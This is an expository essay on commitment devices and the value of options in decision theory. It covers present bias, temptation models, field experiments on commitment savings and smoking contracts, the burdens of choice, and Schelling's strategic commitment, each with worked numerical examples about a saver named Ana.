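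On Thursday a naive writer compares a burden of 2 today with 1.5 tomorrow, and waits. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again, so she writes the report on the day when the burden is greatest. A sophisticated writer realises on Thursday that she would also put it off on Friday. She is therefore choosing between 2 today and 2.25 on Saturday, so she writes it today. But if Friday were the last possible day, she too would put the report off, knowing what she was doing.

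When the task is to collect rewards, foresight can leave Ana worse off. Suppose the contents of the safe grow in value, so that spending them all together gives her 4 units at date 1, 6 at date 2, 10 at date 3 or 16 at date 4. A naive Ana waits at dates 1 and 2 because she expects to hold out for the 16, but she spends at date 3, when 10 now beats half of 16. A sophisticated Ana knows that she would spend at date 3, so at date 2 she would compare 6 with half of 10 and spend. Because she knows this too, at date 1 she compares 4 with half of 6 and spends immediately. She gets 4 units, while the naive Ana gets 10.

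To avoid this, she only needs the safe to stay shut at date 3. At date 2 she would then compare 6 with half of 16 and wait, and at date 1 she would compare 4 with half of 16 and wait too, so she would get the full 16.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if present costs feel b times as large as they are, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost of a task, whereas a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the agents seek rewards instead, the naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the largest possible reward, but the sophisticated agent may collect only a tiny part of it. Removing a small share of the available steps is enough to greatly improve the sophisticated agent's worst case.

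Most people are probably in between, aware that they are weak but wrong about how weak. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) models such people using O'Donoghue and Rabin's distinction between an agent's true β and her belief about her later β. If Ana can choose her own fine, she picks the smallest one she thinks will keep the safe shut, because she would have to pay it if she opened the safe in an emergency. The table shows what happens on an ordinary day if her true β is 0.5.

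| The β Ana expects to have at date 1 | Fine she chooses | What she does at date 1 | Value to her at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too pessimistic) | 3.1 | Leaves the money | 5 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.1 | Leaves the money | 5 |
| 0.55 (slightly too optimistic) | 0.6 | Opens the safe and pays | 2.7 |
| 1 (naive) | None | Opens the safe | 3 |

The slightly optimistic Ana does worst, because she spends the money and also pays the fine. She would have been better off without the contract, even though she knows herself far better than the naive Ana does. John shows that any degree of overconfidence leaves people worse off in this way if they choose the smallest fine they think will work. A larger fine would protect them against this error, but it costs more in an emergency. The pessimistic Ana would then lose 3.1 units, when 1.1 would have been enough.

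### Whose preferences should count

Ana at date 0 wants the money to stay in the safe, but at date 1 she will want to spend it. The lock is worth 2 units to her at date 0. By her standards at date 1, it leaves her 1 unit worse off on an ordinary day and 15 units worse off in an emergency. Deciding whether the lock makes her better off overall seems to require choosing which date's preferences to judge it by.

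One reason to side with the earlier self is that she is impartial between the two dates in dispute. She discounts date 1 and date 2 equally, so she prefers 10 units to 6. John measures a person's welfare the same way, adding up what she gets at each date without favouring any. On that measure the lock is worth 4 on an ordinary day, and it is still worthwhile only if the probability of an emergency is below 2/7. Ana at date 2 would also side with the earlier self, since by then she would rather have the 10. But the two-to-one majority against Ana at date 1 should carry little weight, because it depends on how we divide up the time. If the urge to spend lasted for a month and we counted each day's self separately, the majority could go the other way.

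A defender of the later self can reply that Ana at date 0 may be impartial between the two dates only because neither feels real to her yet. The later Ana, like Rachel during her run, may know more about the burden once she is bearing it. Strotz also holds that it isn't rational to stick to a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date. On this view, the lock lets one person impose her wishes on another who knows more.

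People can also bind their later selves for bad reasons. Strotz asks whether a man should be allowed to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and notes that the common law refuses to enforce many such contracts. Buying on credit can be a milder case, since the buyer gets something now and his later self pays for it.

Strotz favours neither side in principle. He thinks a person over time is in effect many people, so we cannot simply defer to what "the person" wants. He compares the problem to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next eldest takes over. Each brother cares about some of the others more than the rest. The eldest could set up a trust that his successors cannot break, or give more to his favourites while he still can. It's hard to see what respecting the family's preferences would mean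 here. Strotz concludes that the ethical questions are unanswered and may be unanswerable.

He does offer a practical rule, though. If there were no risk, he would let people bind themselves as long as the restriction started a couple of years later, because he trusts a man's judgement in dividing his money between 1960 and 1970 when both are still in the future. He worries about choices that bring a pleasure now and a loss later. The rule seems sensible to me as a test of whether the earlier self is an interested party, and Ana passes it in spirit, since she gains nothing at date 0 by locking the safe.

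We can judge the act at date 0 without settling whose preferences count. Decision theory assesses a choice by the agent's preferences when she makes it, and Ana's preferences at date 0 favor locking the safe if p is below 2/7. Whether she could instead firmly resolve to leave the money alone is a separate dispute. Whose preferences count matters more to a bank or court that has to decide whether to hold her to the arrangement when she asks for the key.

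### What accepting a lock reveals

Someone with consistent preferences has no reason to restrict access to her own savings unless she gets something else in return. Economists have therefore offered people restrictions with no other benefit and counted how many accept. In one experiment in the Philippines, a bank offered 710 clients an account that restricted withdrawals and paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, and 28 per cent opened one.

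Before Ashraf and colleagues offered the account, interviewers asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27 per cent were more patient in the second choice, as present bias would predict, and about 20 per cent were less patient. Women who showed present bias were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, although this estimate is imprecise. Among men, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

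After a year, the average balance of clients offered the account had risen by 411 pesos, or about 8 dollars, more than that of a control group. This difference was roughly four fifths of their starting balance, but the estimate is again imprecise, and half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit. Marketers had also visited a third group to encourage saving without mentioning the new account. Clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely than this group to increase their savings by over a fifth, so the account seems to have had an effect beyond that of encouragement alone.

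People may want a commitment savings account for reasons unrelated to a later self. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that being offered an account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on durable goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who puts her savings out of her husband's reach is restraining him, and her own preferences could be consistent over time.

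Some people may accept a restriction without having thought much about it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this by offering gym members contracts to attend more often and contracts to attend less often. Someone who struggles to get to the gym might want the first kind but should have no use for the second. Yet about half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer.

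Carrera and colleagues found that whether members accepted a contract had little connection to whether they were present-biased or believed they were. Giving members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The contracts did increase exercise, but the researchers estimated that offering them left members worse off overall, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have produced the same increase more efficiently. Signing a contract is therefore weak evidence that a person had a good reason to bind herself.

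A refusal is also hard to interpret. A naive Ana refuses a lock because she thinks she doesn't need one, and a sophisticated Ana refuses it if p is above 2/7. If she can choose a fine instead, the sophisticated Ana may also refuse because she knows that only a very large fine would stop her and she can't risk having to pay it. Present bias can therefore be widespread even if few people want commitment devices, and strong demand for the devices doesn't prove that people use them well.

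### Contracts that people fail to keep

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial in the Philippines in which a bank offered 781 smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients then took a urine test for nicotine and got their money back if they passed. If they failed, the money went to charity. Eighty-three people signed up, and their average balance reached about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

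Two thirds of those who signed failed the test at six months. But in a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed. That is a large effect for an offer that only 11 per cent accepted, because the signers who passed at six months made up less than 4 per cent of everyone offered the account. Either nearly all of them would otherwise have gone on smoking, or the offer also helped some people who failed or never signed, or chance inflated the measured effect.

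The effect may have come from the weekly visits most clients had from a deposit collector rather than from the money at stake, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much the visits contributed. Clients who lost their deposits may still have been right to sign up, since staking 550 pesos on a one-in-three chance of giving up smoking may be a good bet. Giné and colleagues also mention clients who failed the test but said they had spent less on cigarettes.

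The choices in John's trial, which tested the kind of contract in the table above, are harder to defend. All 913 participants, from low-income areas of the Philippines, drew up a savings plan and received an ordinary account. John then offered half of them a contract to pay in fixed instalments, with a penalty for default that they chose themselves. Another quarter received an offer of an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest received neither offer. According to John's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics trials, 114 of the 423 people offered the instalment contract accepted it, and clients defaulted if they fell three instalments behind.

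By the date they had set for their goals, people offered the contract had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, while people offered the withdrawal account had saved 148 pesos more. But 55 per cent of those who signed the contract defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. A few large savers can raise the average even if most signers lose money.

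Bad luck could explain some defaults, just as an emergency could make Ana pay a fine she had been right to accept. But John argues that random misfortunes would have been spread more evenly over the period, whereas most clients either completed the plan or stopped paying right after the opening deposit. People who were merely unsure of their willpower would have chosen large penalties or not signed up, and few of them would have defaulted. Overconfidence explains the defaults better, because among people with similar present bias, those who seemed more aware of it were less likely to sign, and those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The measure of awareness is indirect, though, because it combines answers about money with answers about temptation.

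This would also explain why learning about their own inconsistency made gym members less keen on contracts. Someone who learns that she has less self-control than she thought may realise that the contract on offer is too weak to change her behaviour. In John's review of earlier trials, only 20 per cent of people who bet on their own weight loss won, whereas 97 per cent of data-entry workers met their targets under contracts that halved a day's earnings if they fell short. The workers chose cautious targets but did not set the size of the penalty.

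A much weaker device can sometimes work better than a penalty. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) randomly offered men in Malawi at high risk of HIV either an appointment for a test or a contract to lose money if they did not get tested. Most of the men who took the contract lost their money. Appointments more than doubled the testing rate, and the effect was concentrated among men who had shown that they wanted a way to commit themselves.

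A man with an appointment can still stay at home without losing a deposit. In an earlier draft, Derksen and colleagues suggest that appointments also help people who would otherwise forget, which a fine does not do. The result may not apply to Ana, because an appointment sets a time for something a person has been putting off, whereas she has to avoid doing something for as long as the key is within reach.

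## Options that help or harm merely by being available

Suppose Ana is sure that she would leave the money alone for a year even with the key in her drawer, and a bank offers to keep the key for her. On Strotz's account, she has no use for the offer, because a restriction helps only people who would otherwise depart from their plans. But she may still want to accept, because with the key at home she will think of the money whenever she passes a shop window and have to talk herself out of spending it each time.

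This would break the second of the six conditions, that options are free to hold and do not matter in themselves. Ana never uses the option that bothers her, so someone who looked only at how she uses her money would see no harm.

### The cost of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but knows she will crave the hamburger by noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant even if she expects to resist the craving at a restaurant that serves both. In that case, she ranks a menu with only the vegetarian dish above a menu with both dishes, and the menu with both above a menu with only the hamburger.

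Someone who cares only about what she eats, and knows what she will choose, could not have this ranking. She would find the menu with both dishes exactly as good as a menu with only the dish she will pick, whether that is the vegetarian dish or the hamburger. The menu with both can rank strictly between the other two only if the hamburger affects her without her eating it.

Gul and Pesendorfer allow for this with an axiom they call set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B:

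A ≽ B implies A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Kreps's benchmark agent, by contrast, would find A and A ∪ B equally good. The new axiom rests on two assumptions about temptation. An unchosen option can never make the agent better off, and only the most tempting option on the menu can make her worse off. Suppose she faces the combined menu, picks x and is most tempted by y. Whichever original menu contains x is at least as good as the combined one, because she could still pick x and would face no stronger temptation. Whichever contains y is no better than the combined one, because it has the same temptation and fewer options. So the combined menu cannot be better than both original menus or worse than both.

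Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent satisfies this axiom, along with versions of the usual axioms of expected utility, exactly when she values menus by the formula

V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over all the options in M. The function u is her commitment utility, which is what an option is worth to her when it is the only one on the menu. The function v is her temptation utility, which measures how strongly an option attracts her when the time comes. She picks the option with the highest sum of the two. The cost of self-control is the temptation utility of the most tempting option minus that of the option she picks. A menu is therefore worth the commitment utility of her choice, less the cost of making it.

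Suppose that for Ana, saving has a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 0, and spending has a commitment utility of 2. The table shows what happens when the temptation utility of spending is 5 and when it is 9.

| Menu | Temptation utility of spending | What Ana does | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving only | Either | Saves | 0 | 10 |
| Spending only | Either | Spends | 0 | 2 |
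| Both | 5 | Saves, since 10 + 0 is more than 2 + 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | Spends, since 2 + 9 is more than 10 + 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the third row, Ana does the same thing she would do if the bank had the key, but she ends up 5 units worse off. In the fourth row, she gives in without a struggle, so she gets the 2 units that spending is worth to her. With these numbers, she resists any temptation below 8, and the bank's offer is then worth the strength of the temptation. For stronger temptations, the offer is worth 8, the difference between the value of saving and the value of spending.

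In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Ana's preferences do not change between Monday and Friday. Even as she reaches for the key on Friday, she would still rather have only the option to save than have both options, so they conclude that removing the temptation makes her unambiguously better off. In Strotz's model, the later Ana wants to spend, so removing the option frustrates her, and we have to ask whose preferences should count. If Ana always gives in, however, she behaves the same way in both models, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which is right. A sceptic could say that someone who spends the money on Friday must, at that moment, want to be able to spend it.

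The two theories also disagree about fines. For the present-biased Ana of the last section, a fine that kept the safe shut on an ordinary day was as good as a lock. Now suppose that the temptation is 9, and that a fine lowers the commitment utility of spending from 2 to 0 without making it any less tempting. Ana compares 10 with 0 + 9 and saves, but the menu is worth only 10 − 9 = 1. The fine has stopped her from spending but left her worse off than when she gave in. If the fine also lowers the temptation to 7, the menu is worth 3, which is better but still far less than the 10 she would get by handing over the key.

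Temptation does not justify destroying the only key to a safe full of money if Ana would rather spend the money foolishly than lose it. By set betweenness, being able to save or spend is at least as good for her as being able only to spend, so she must prefer keeping the key, however strong the temptation. But destroying the key can be rational if the safe holds whisky. Suppose staying sober has a commitment utility and a temptation utility of 0, while drinking has a commitment utility of −6 and a temptation utility of 4. If she kept the key, she would not drink, because −6 + 4 is less than 0, but resisting would lower her utility by 4. She is therefore better off by 4 if she destroys the key.

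### An experiment with a tempting story

It is hard to find out whether people like this exist, because those who ask for a restriction usually get it, so nobody learns whether they would have resisted without it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment on 120 people at New York University. Each participant wrote down something strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter glanced at it in front of the group and looked surprised.

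The subjects then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second, for up to an hour. Five times, they had to report the last number they had seen, and they earned 2 dollars for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task gave up the pay for one of the five answers. Before starting, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access with the lower pay, and a choice to be made during the task. With a probability of one half, a subject got the choice regardless of the ranking, so some subjects who preferred no access still had the story available. Otherwise, a lottery picked the menu, with better odds for those the subject had ranked higher.

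Forty-three subjects, or 36 per cent, ranked no access first, the choice second and certain access last. If everyone had ranked the menus at random, about 8 per cent would have given this order. The share fell to 23 per cent when Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the subject would give up a little money or time for it. Only three subjects, or 2.5 per cent, ranked no access first and the choice no better than certain access. Standard models of dynamic inconsistency predict this ranking for people who foresee that they will give in.

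A person who thinks she might give in could also rank the choice in the middle, because it would leave her some chance of doing what she wants. But when Toussaert paid subjects to guess what someone with the same ranking would do, only one of the 43 guessed that the person would read the story. Of the 27 who went on to face the choice, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other subjects who faced it.

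Having the choice may also have made people worse at the task. Among those who had it, 32 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those with no access. The gap is nearly as large after allowing for differences in how the two groups ranked the menus, but the experiment was too small to measure it well. If the effect is real, subjects may have had a financial reason to want the story removed. Those with the choice gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers, which cost them 80 cents, while the most they could offer for a better menu was 50 cents. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula does not specify what the cost of self-control consists of, so it could include lost concentration. The stakes were small, though, and a stranger's gossip is less tempting than 10,000 dollars.

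Toussaert points out that a ban on smoking in public places may help former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway, because it saves them the effort of resisting. An official who counts only the people who stop smoking will underestimate the ban's benefit. A tax on cigarettes would not help these former smokers unless it made smoking less tempting.

### Deciding and answering for the decision

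Options can bring burdens other than temptation. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin collected several in a 1982 essay, reprinted as *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?* (Stanners, 2017) discusses each burden on Dworkin's list in turn, beginning with the effort of assessing and comparing the options. This effort may be large because a single option is complicated, like a new surgical procedure, or because there are many simple ones, like shirts in a shop.

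This effort can make a larger menu worse if a shopper can't ignore the extra shirts because she doesn't know which ones they are. Lu, Chen and Chang (2005) model this problem in *Are More Alternatives Better for Decision-Makers?* An agent can't tell good options from bad until she examines them. She decides how many to examine and takes the best she finds, but each examination reduces her payoff by a fixed amount. In their numerical example, the option that ranks k-th on the menu is worth 1,000 − k², and each examination subtracts 5. With 20 options, she should examine five or six, for an expected net benefit of 956.5. With 30, she should examine eight, and her expected net benefit falls to 941.4.

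The loss in this example depends on the unusual assumption that the agent cares only about how her choice ranks among the options, so the third-best of 30 shirts is worth no more to her than the third-best of 20. Lu and colleagues also consider adding one option with a fixed value to the original 20. A poor or middling addition lowers the net benefit slightly, to about 955, because the agent may waste effort on it. An addition better than all the others raises it to 961.4. So even when deciding takes effort, whether a larger menu is worse depends on what the new options are like and how easily the agent can recognise the bad ones.

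Ana has only two options on Friday, but if she has to choose between them every week, the bother of deciding is a reason not to keep the key, as the bank's fee for storing it was.

The second drawback on Dworkin's list is responsibility. Stanners describes Dworkin's example of a woman who learns that she may end her pregnancy if the foetus has Down's syndrome. Before she had this option, nobody would have held her responsible for the birth of a child with the condition, but now others will hold her responsible whatever she decides and expect her to get a very serious decision right.

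In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman explains why having an option can harm someone even if she uses it well. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but she can no longer be absent without having refused. If simply being absent would have been best for her, going is second best and refusing is worst, then she should accept, but she will still be worse off than if she had never been invited. Asking her beforehand whether she would like an invitation does not help, because that question puts her in the same awkward position.

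An offer can also do harm through what it implies. Velleman imagines a teacher who offers extra lessons to a student who doesn't need them. The offer may damage the student's confidence so badly that he soon does need them. Taking the lessons may then be his best choice, but he would have been better off without the offer.

The third harm Dworkin attributes to having more options is pressure to conform. Where duelling is the normal way to settle a quarrel, a man who could fight but declines loses his neighbours' respect. Velleman argues that a law against duelling protects him because it lets him avoid the fight without having chosen to. He is under pressure even if his neighbours don't deliberately apply it, because they would regard his refusal as his own choice.

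Dworkin also discusses blood donors. Once people can sell their blood, a donor who gives it away has turned down a payment, and knows that a hospital could have bought the blood from someone else. Dworkin quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who says the gift then loses most of its significance. Stanners replies that a person can still give selflessly when payment is available. That seems correct, but a donor may also have cared about being needed, and the market does take that away.

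Getting rid of an unwanted option can leave someone worse off than never having had it. Suppose Ana has the only key to a safe containing money, and her brother is short of money. As long as she has the key, she is choosing each week not to help him, and he may resent it. If she had never had the key, he would not have thought of asking her. But if she throws it into a river, he can ask why, and "I didn't want to have to refuse you" is not a comforting answer. Destroying the key can spare her the weekly decision, but she then has to justify having destroyed it. She would be better off if she lost the key by accident, or if other people never learned that she had it.

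### Regret and choice overload

Regret can also make an extra option harmful. Suppose Ana can invest in either a café or a bakery. Exactly one of them will succeed, each is equally likely to, and backing the right one is worth 10 units to her, so either choice has an expected value of 5. But half the time she will learn that she turned down the winner, and suppose this regret is as bad for her as losing 3 units. Having both options is then worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, whereas having only the café would be worth 5, because she would have turned nothing down. Dropping the bakery in advance therefore gains her up to 1.5 units, provided she would regret that less than turning it down later.

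The psychologist Barry Schwartz has argued that as choices multiply, regret and related burdens make people in rich countries worse off. Schwartz reports in Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice* that "maximizers", who try to find the best of everything, were less satisfied with life and more depressed than people who settle for good enough. This is a correlation, and unhappiness may make people harder to please. Collins notes in *Barry Schwartz's The Paradox of Choice* that maximizers make better decisions by objective measures. Whether they are worse off overall depends on how we weigh the results of their choices against their feelings about them.

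A well-known experiment with chocolates gives similarly mixed results. Postrel's *I'm Pro-Choice* reports that people who chose from 6 chocolates were more satisfied with what they ate than people who chose from 30. But people who picked one chocolate and were given another were much less satisfied than either group. Reason's *Multitudes In the Valley of Decision* adds that people with the larger selection found choosing both harder and more enjoyable.

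Later reviews suggest that large menus do not generally cause such harm. *Do we have too much choice?* (Schmidt, 2025) discusses two of these reviews. In 2010 Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed 50 studies and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. Some studies showed harm from larger menus, some showed a benefit, and others showed no difference. In 2015 Chernev and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on how difficult the decision is, whether one option stands out, how well people already know their own tastes, and whether they have to choose something or are just looking. Larger menus could therefore be harmful in some situations and beneficial in others, even though the average effect is close to zero.

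Schmidt adds that most of these studies measure how people feel about a single decision soon after they make it. A shopper may spend a tiresome afternoon finding the right jeans and then buy the same kind for years. The studies are also mostly about shopping, and they compare long lists with short ones. They are weak evidence about whether Ana would be happier without a key, because a choice between two options isn't confusing.

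### Freedom of choice as a good in itself

The second condition can also fail because the mere presence of an option helps rather than harms. If Ana values being able to choose, having the key benefits her even if she never uses it and never learns anything that would make her want to. This benefit differs from the option value discussed earlier, which came entirely from the chance that she would do something better with the key than without it.

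Schmidt presents the philosopher Thomas Hurka's argument that acting as an agent involves rejecting alternatives, which someone with no alternatives cannot do. On this argument, saving is something Ana does only if she has the key to the safe and leaves it shut. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that living autonomously makes a person's life go better in at least one respect whether or not she cares about it. On that view, Ana could be losing something of value when she hands over the key, even if she is glad to be rid of it.

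Suppose that being able to choose is worth f units to Ana. With a temptation of 5, keeping the key is worth 5 + f and giving it to the bank is worth 10, so she should keep it if f is more than 5. Even if choice is valuable in itself, we need to know how valuable it is to decide whether she should keep the key. Schmidt defends expanding people's choices well beyond what rich countries now offer, but accepts that the intrinsic value of choice may shrink as choices accumulate and that other harms can outweigh it.

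Schmidt relies more on what he calls the non-specific value of choice, which is the usefulness of having options before we know which ones will matter. Much of this is option value again, but applied to a whole life instead of a single decision, and people tend to underestimate how much they will change.

How we count options also matters. In Schmidt's example, a man can choose between two bottles of wine and a woman can choose between two cellars full of it. Both have two options, but the woman has far more choice. Ana likewise has only two options on Friday, but one of them includes everything that 10,000 dollars could buy. If she destroys the key to prevent one bad purchase, she loses all the good ones too. Schmidt similarly argues that nobody would cut people's incomes to stop them from smoking when it is possible to restrict cigarettes instead.

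Removing an option can give a person more options over her lifetime. Tobacco kills up to half of those who smoke, so the freedom to start smoking may deprive a person of many later freedoms. If the safe held an addictive drug, Ana could destroy the key out of concern for her own freedom. That reasoning doesn't apply to the money, unless she would spend it on something just as destructive.

Toussaert's results are weak evidence that some people value choice for its own sake. Twenty-five subjects ranked having the choice first and having no access to the story second. Only three of them guessed that a person with their ranking would read the story, so most do not seem to have wanted the choice in order to use it. But only ten were willing to pay anything to have the choice instead of no access, so for many the preference was weak at best.

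### Whether the theory rules anything out

One objection to counting the menu as part of what Ana gets is that we could then explain whatever she does. If she pays to be rid of the key, we can say that it tempted her, and if she pays to keep it, we can say that she enjoys having the choice. The objection is correct for any single act, because we can always pick a temptation utility that fits. Whether all utility theory is empty in this way is a separate question.

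A theory of menus implies many rankings at once, however, and people's choices can contradict them. If a menu with only saving is worth 10 to Ana and one with only spending is worth 2, set betweenness requires the menu with both to be worth from 2 to 10. Suppose she could also gamble the money, and gambling tempts her more than spending, so a menu of saving and gambling is worth only 3. If she would still save with all three options available, the menu with all three must also be worth 3, because only the strongest temptation counts. The theory also requires that if adding an option makes a menu better, she chooses that option from the larger menu.

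Set betweenness makes testable predictions, and many people violate them. It forbids ranking having a choice between two alternatives above both of them or below both. In Toussaert's experiment, 41 of the 120 subjects ranked having the choice above both alternatives, and 8 ranked it below both. The eight may have expected to feel guilty if they read the story when they could have abstained. When Toussaert counted only preferences that subjects would pay for, about a quarter of the subjects still had forbidden rankings.

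Theorists can respond to such failures by loosening the axioms, but the objection then returns in another form. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that set betweenness rules out some ordinary temptations. A dieter who wants to eat broccoli may find it worse to have both cake and crisps in the house than to have only one of them, either because she doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty, or because two snacks are harder to resist than one. If she can't avoid having ice cream in the house, she may want low-fat frozen yoghurt there too, as a less harmful way of giving in.

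Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first is that every menu contains an option that the agent would be at least as happy to commit to as to keep the whole menu. The second starts from the idea that an option can improve a menu only if she sometimes chooses it. If adding yoghurt improves a menu of broccoli and ice cream, the dieter must sometimes eat it instead of the broccoli, so she strictly prefers broccoli alone to a menu of broccoli and yoghurt. These axioms allow for the eight subjects who ranked having the choice last, but still exclude the 41 who ranked it first, who must have had a reason other than temptation.

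Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, loosen the theory further. They describe a gambler who would rather see a film than gamble heavily. When the evening comes, she prefers the casino to the film, telling herself that she will only play a little, and then gambles heavily, as she usually does. Earlier models cannot account for this, because in them an agent certain to gamble heavily at the casino would see no advantage in going there. Kopylov and Noor add an intermediate stage at which she begins to doubt her own aims. They still impose some limits, such as that a menu can never tempt her away from a larger menu that includes all its options.

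Each extension lets the theory fit more behaviour and so makes it harder to refute. Dekel and colleagues concede that no behaviour can prove that someone was tempted, since other motives could produce the same rankings. But under the theory, some behaviour can still count against temptation as an explanation. Suppose Ana says she wants to destroy the key because the money tempts her, and that she would rather spend the money than lose it. The bank's offer to keep the key for a year would remove the temptation and leave her with 10,000 dollars. If she turns down the offer and throws the key into the river, either she doubts that the bank would keep its word or temptation was not her reason.

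## Giving up options to change what other people do

Ana may also want to get rid of the key because someone else would react to the options she has, which the third of the six conditions ruled out. If a robber would stay away from a house without a key, keeping the key can cost her 10,000 dollars even if her tastes never change and the money never tempts her.

"The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory. In one example from the 1956 essay, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants to pay only 16,000. The seller would accept 16,000 rather than lose the sale, but he knows that the buyer would pay more, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim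 that 16,000 is the limit.

The buyer can solve this by making it true. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so he takes it, and the buyer never pays the $5,000.

Schelling also considers a buyer who likes the house because it is near his business. If he moved the business, the house would be worth only 16,000 to him, and he could prove it. But he would be no better off than if he had paid 20,000, because the house would lose as much value to him as he saved on the price. Anyone who destroys something to win a concession faces the same problem, as in the example of Ana's key.

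### An army burns its bridge

The usual example of this tactic is an army that burns the bridge behind it. In an exercise from Collins's *Game theory exercises*, two city states, Atlantis and El Dorado, claim an island between them, and each has built a bridge to it. Atlantis has sent troops across. El Dorado must attack them or concede the island, and if it attacks, Atlantis must fight or retreat. The exercise gives some of the payoffs below. The other two, 4 for Atlantis if it keeps the island unopposed and 0 for El Dorado if there is a battle, are assumptions added to complete the game.

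| Outcome | El Dorado gets | Atlantis gets |
|---|---|---|
| El Dorado concedes | 2 | 4 |
| El Dorado attacks and Atlantis retreats | 3 | 2 |
| El Dorado attacks and Atlantis fights | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. If El Dorado attacks while the bridge is standing, Atlantis will retreat, because retreating gives it 2 rather than 1. El Dorado can foresee this, so it attacks, which gives it 3 rather than the 2 it would get by conceding. Atlantis then retreats and ends up with 2.

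Now suppose that Atlantis burns its own bridge in full view before El Dorado decides. If El Dorado attacks, the troops have to fight, and El Dorado gets 0. El Dorado therefore concedes, and Atlantis gets 4. Atlantis has doubled its payoff by destroying an option it would otherwise have used.

The proof that an extra option cannot hurt still holds once an attack has happened, when Atlantis would rather have the bridge. Burning the bridge helps only because it prevents the attack, and the proof rests on the assumption that removing an option does not change what others do. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), the economist Reinhard Selten later formalised Schelling's ideas about credible threats and limiting one's own alternatives.

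Penalizing an option can have the same effect as removing it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes a commitment as a move that visibly and irreversibly lowers some of a player's own payoffs. In Schelling's example, a player called Column chooses left or right, and then a player called Row sees that choice and goes up or down.

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
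|---|---|---|
| Row goes up | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row goes down | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Without any commitment, Row would answer left by going up and right by going down. Column therefore expects 5 from left and 2 from right, and chooses left, so Row gets 2. But suppose Row first arranges to lose 5 if he goes up. Going up would now leave him with −3 or −4, so he will go down whatever Column does. Column then prefers right, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Row gets 5 instead of 2, although the arrangement lowered some of his payoffs and raised none.

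### Ana and the robber

Suppose attacking Ana's house would cost a robber 1,000 dollars in trouble and risk. If she keeps the key to her safe there, he can threaten her until she opens it, and leave with 10,000 dollars. She could instead give the key to a bank and arrange for the safe to be opened only with a week's notice. She would then lose ready access to her money, and that access is worth 500 dollars to her.

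| Ana's arrangement | What the robber expects to gain | What he does | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the house | 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 | Attacks | 10,000 |
| Key gone, and he knows it | −1,000 | Stays away | 500 |
| Key gone, but he doesn't know | 9,000, though he will get −1,000 | Attacks | 500, plus any harm he does |

If he knows, she is 9,500 dollars better off without the key. If he doesn't, he breaks in anyway, but she still keeps the 10,000. However, he may be dangerous if he can't get what he came for. If meeting him in that state would be as bad for her as losing 15,000 dollars, she would have done better to keep the key and hand over the money.

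Let q be the chance that the robber attacks even though the key is gone. Ana then loses 500 + 15,000q dollars on average, which is less than 10,000 only if q is below about 63 per cent. Her choice also depends on how likely a robber is in the first place. If he would certainly stay away once the key was gone, giving it up is worth the 500 dollars when the chance that he would otherwise come is above 5 per cent. If one robber in three would attack regardless, that chance has to be above 10 per cent, so in a quiet village she should probably keep the key.

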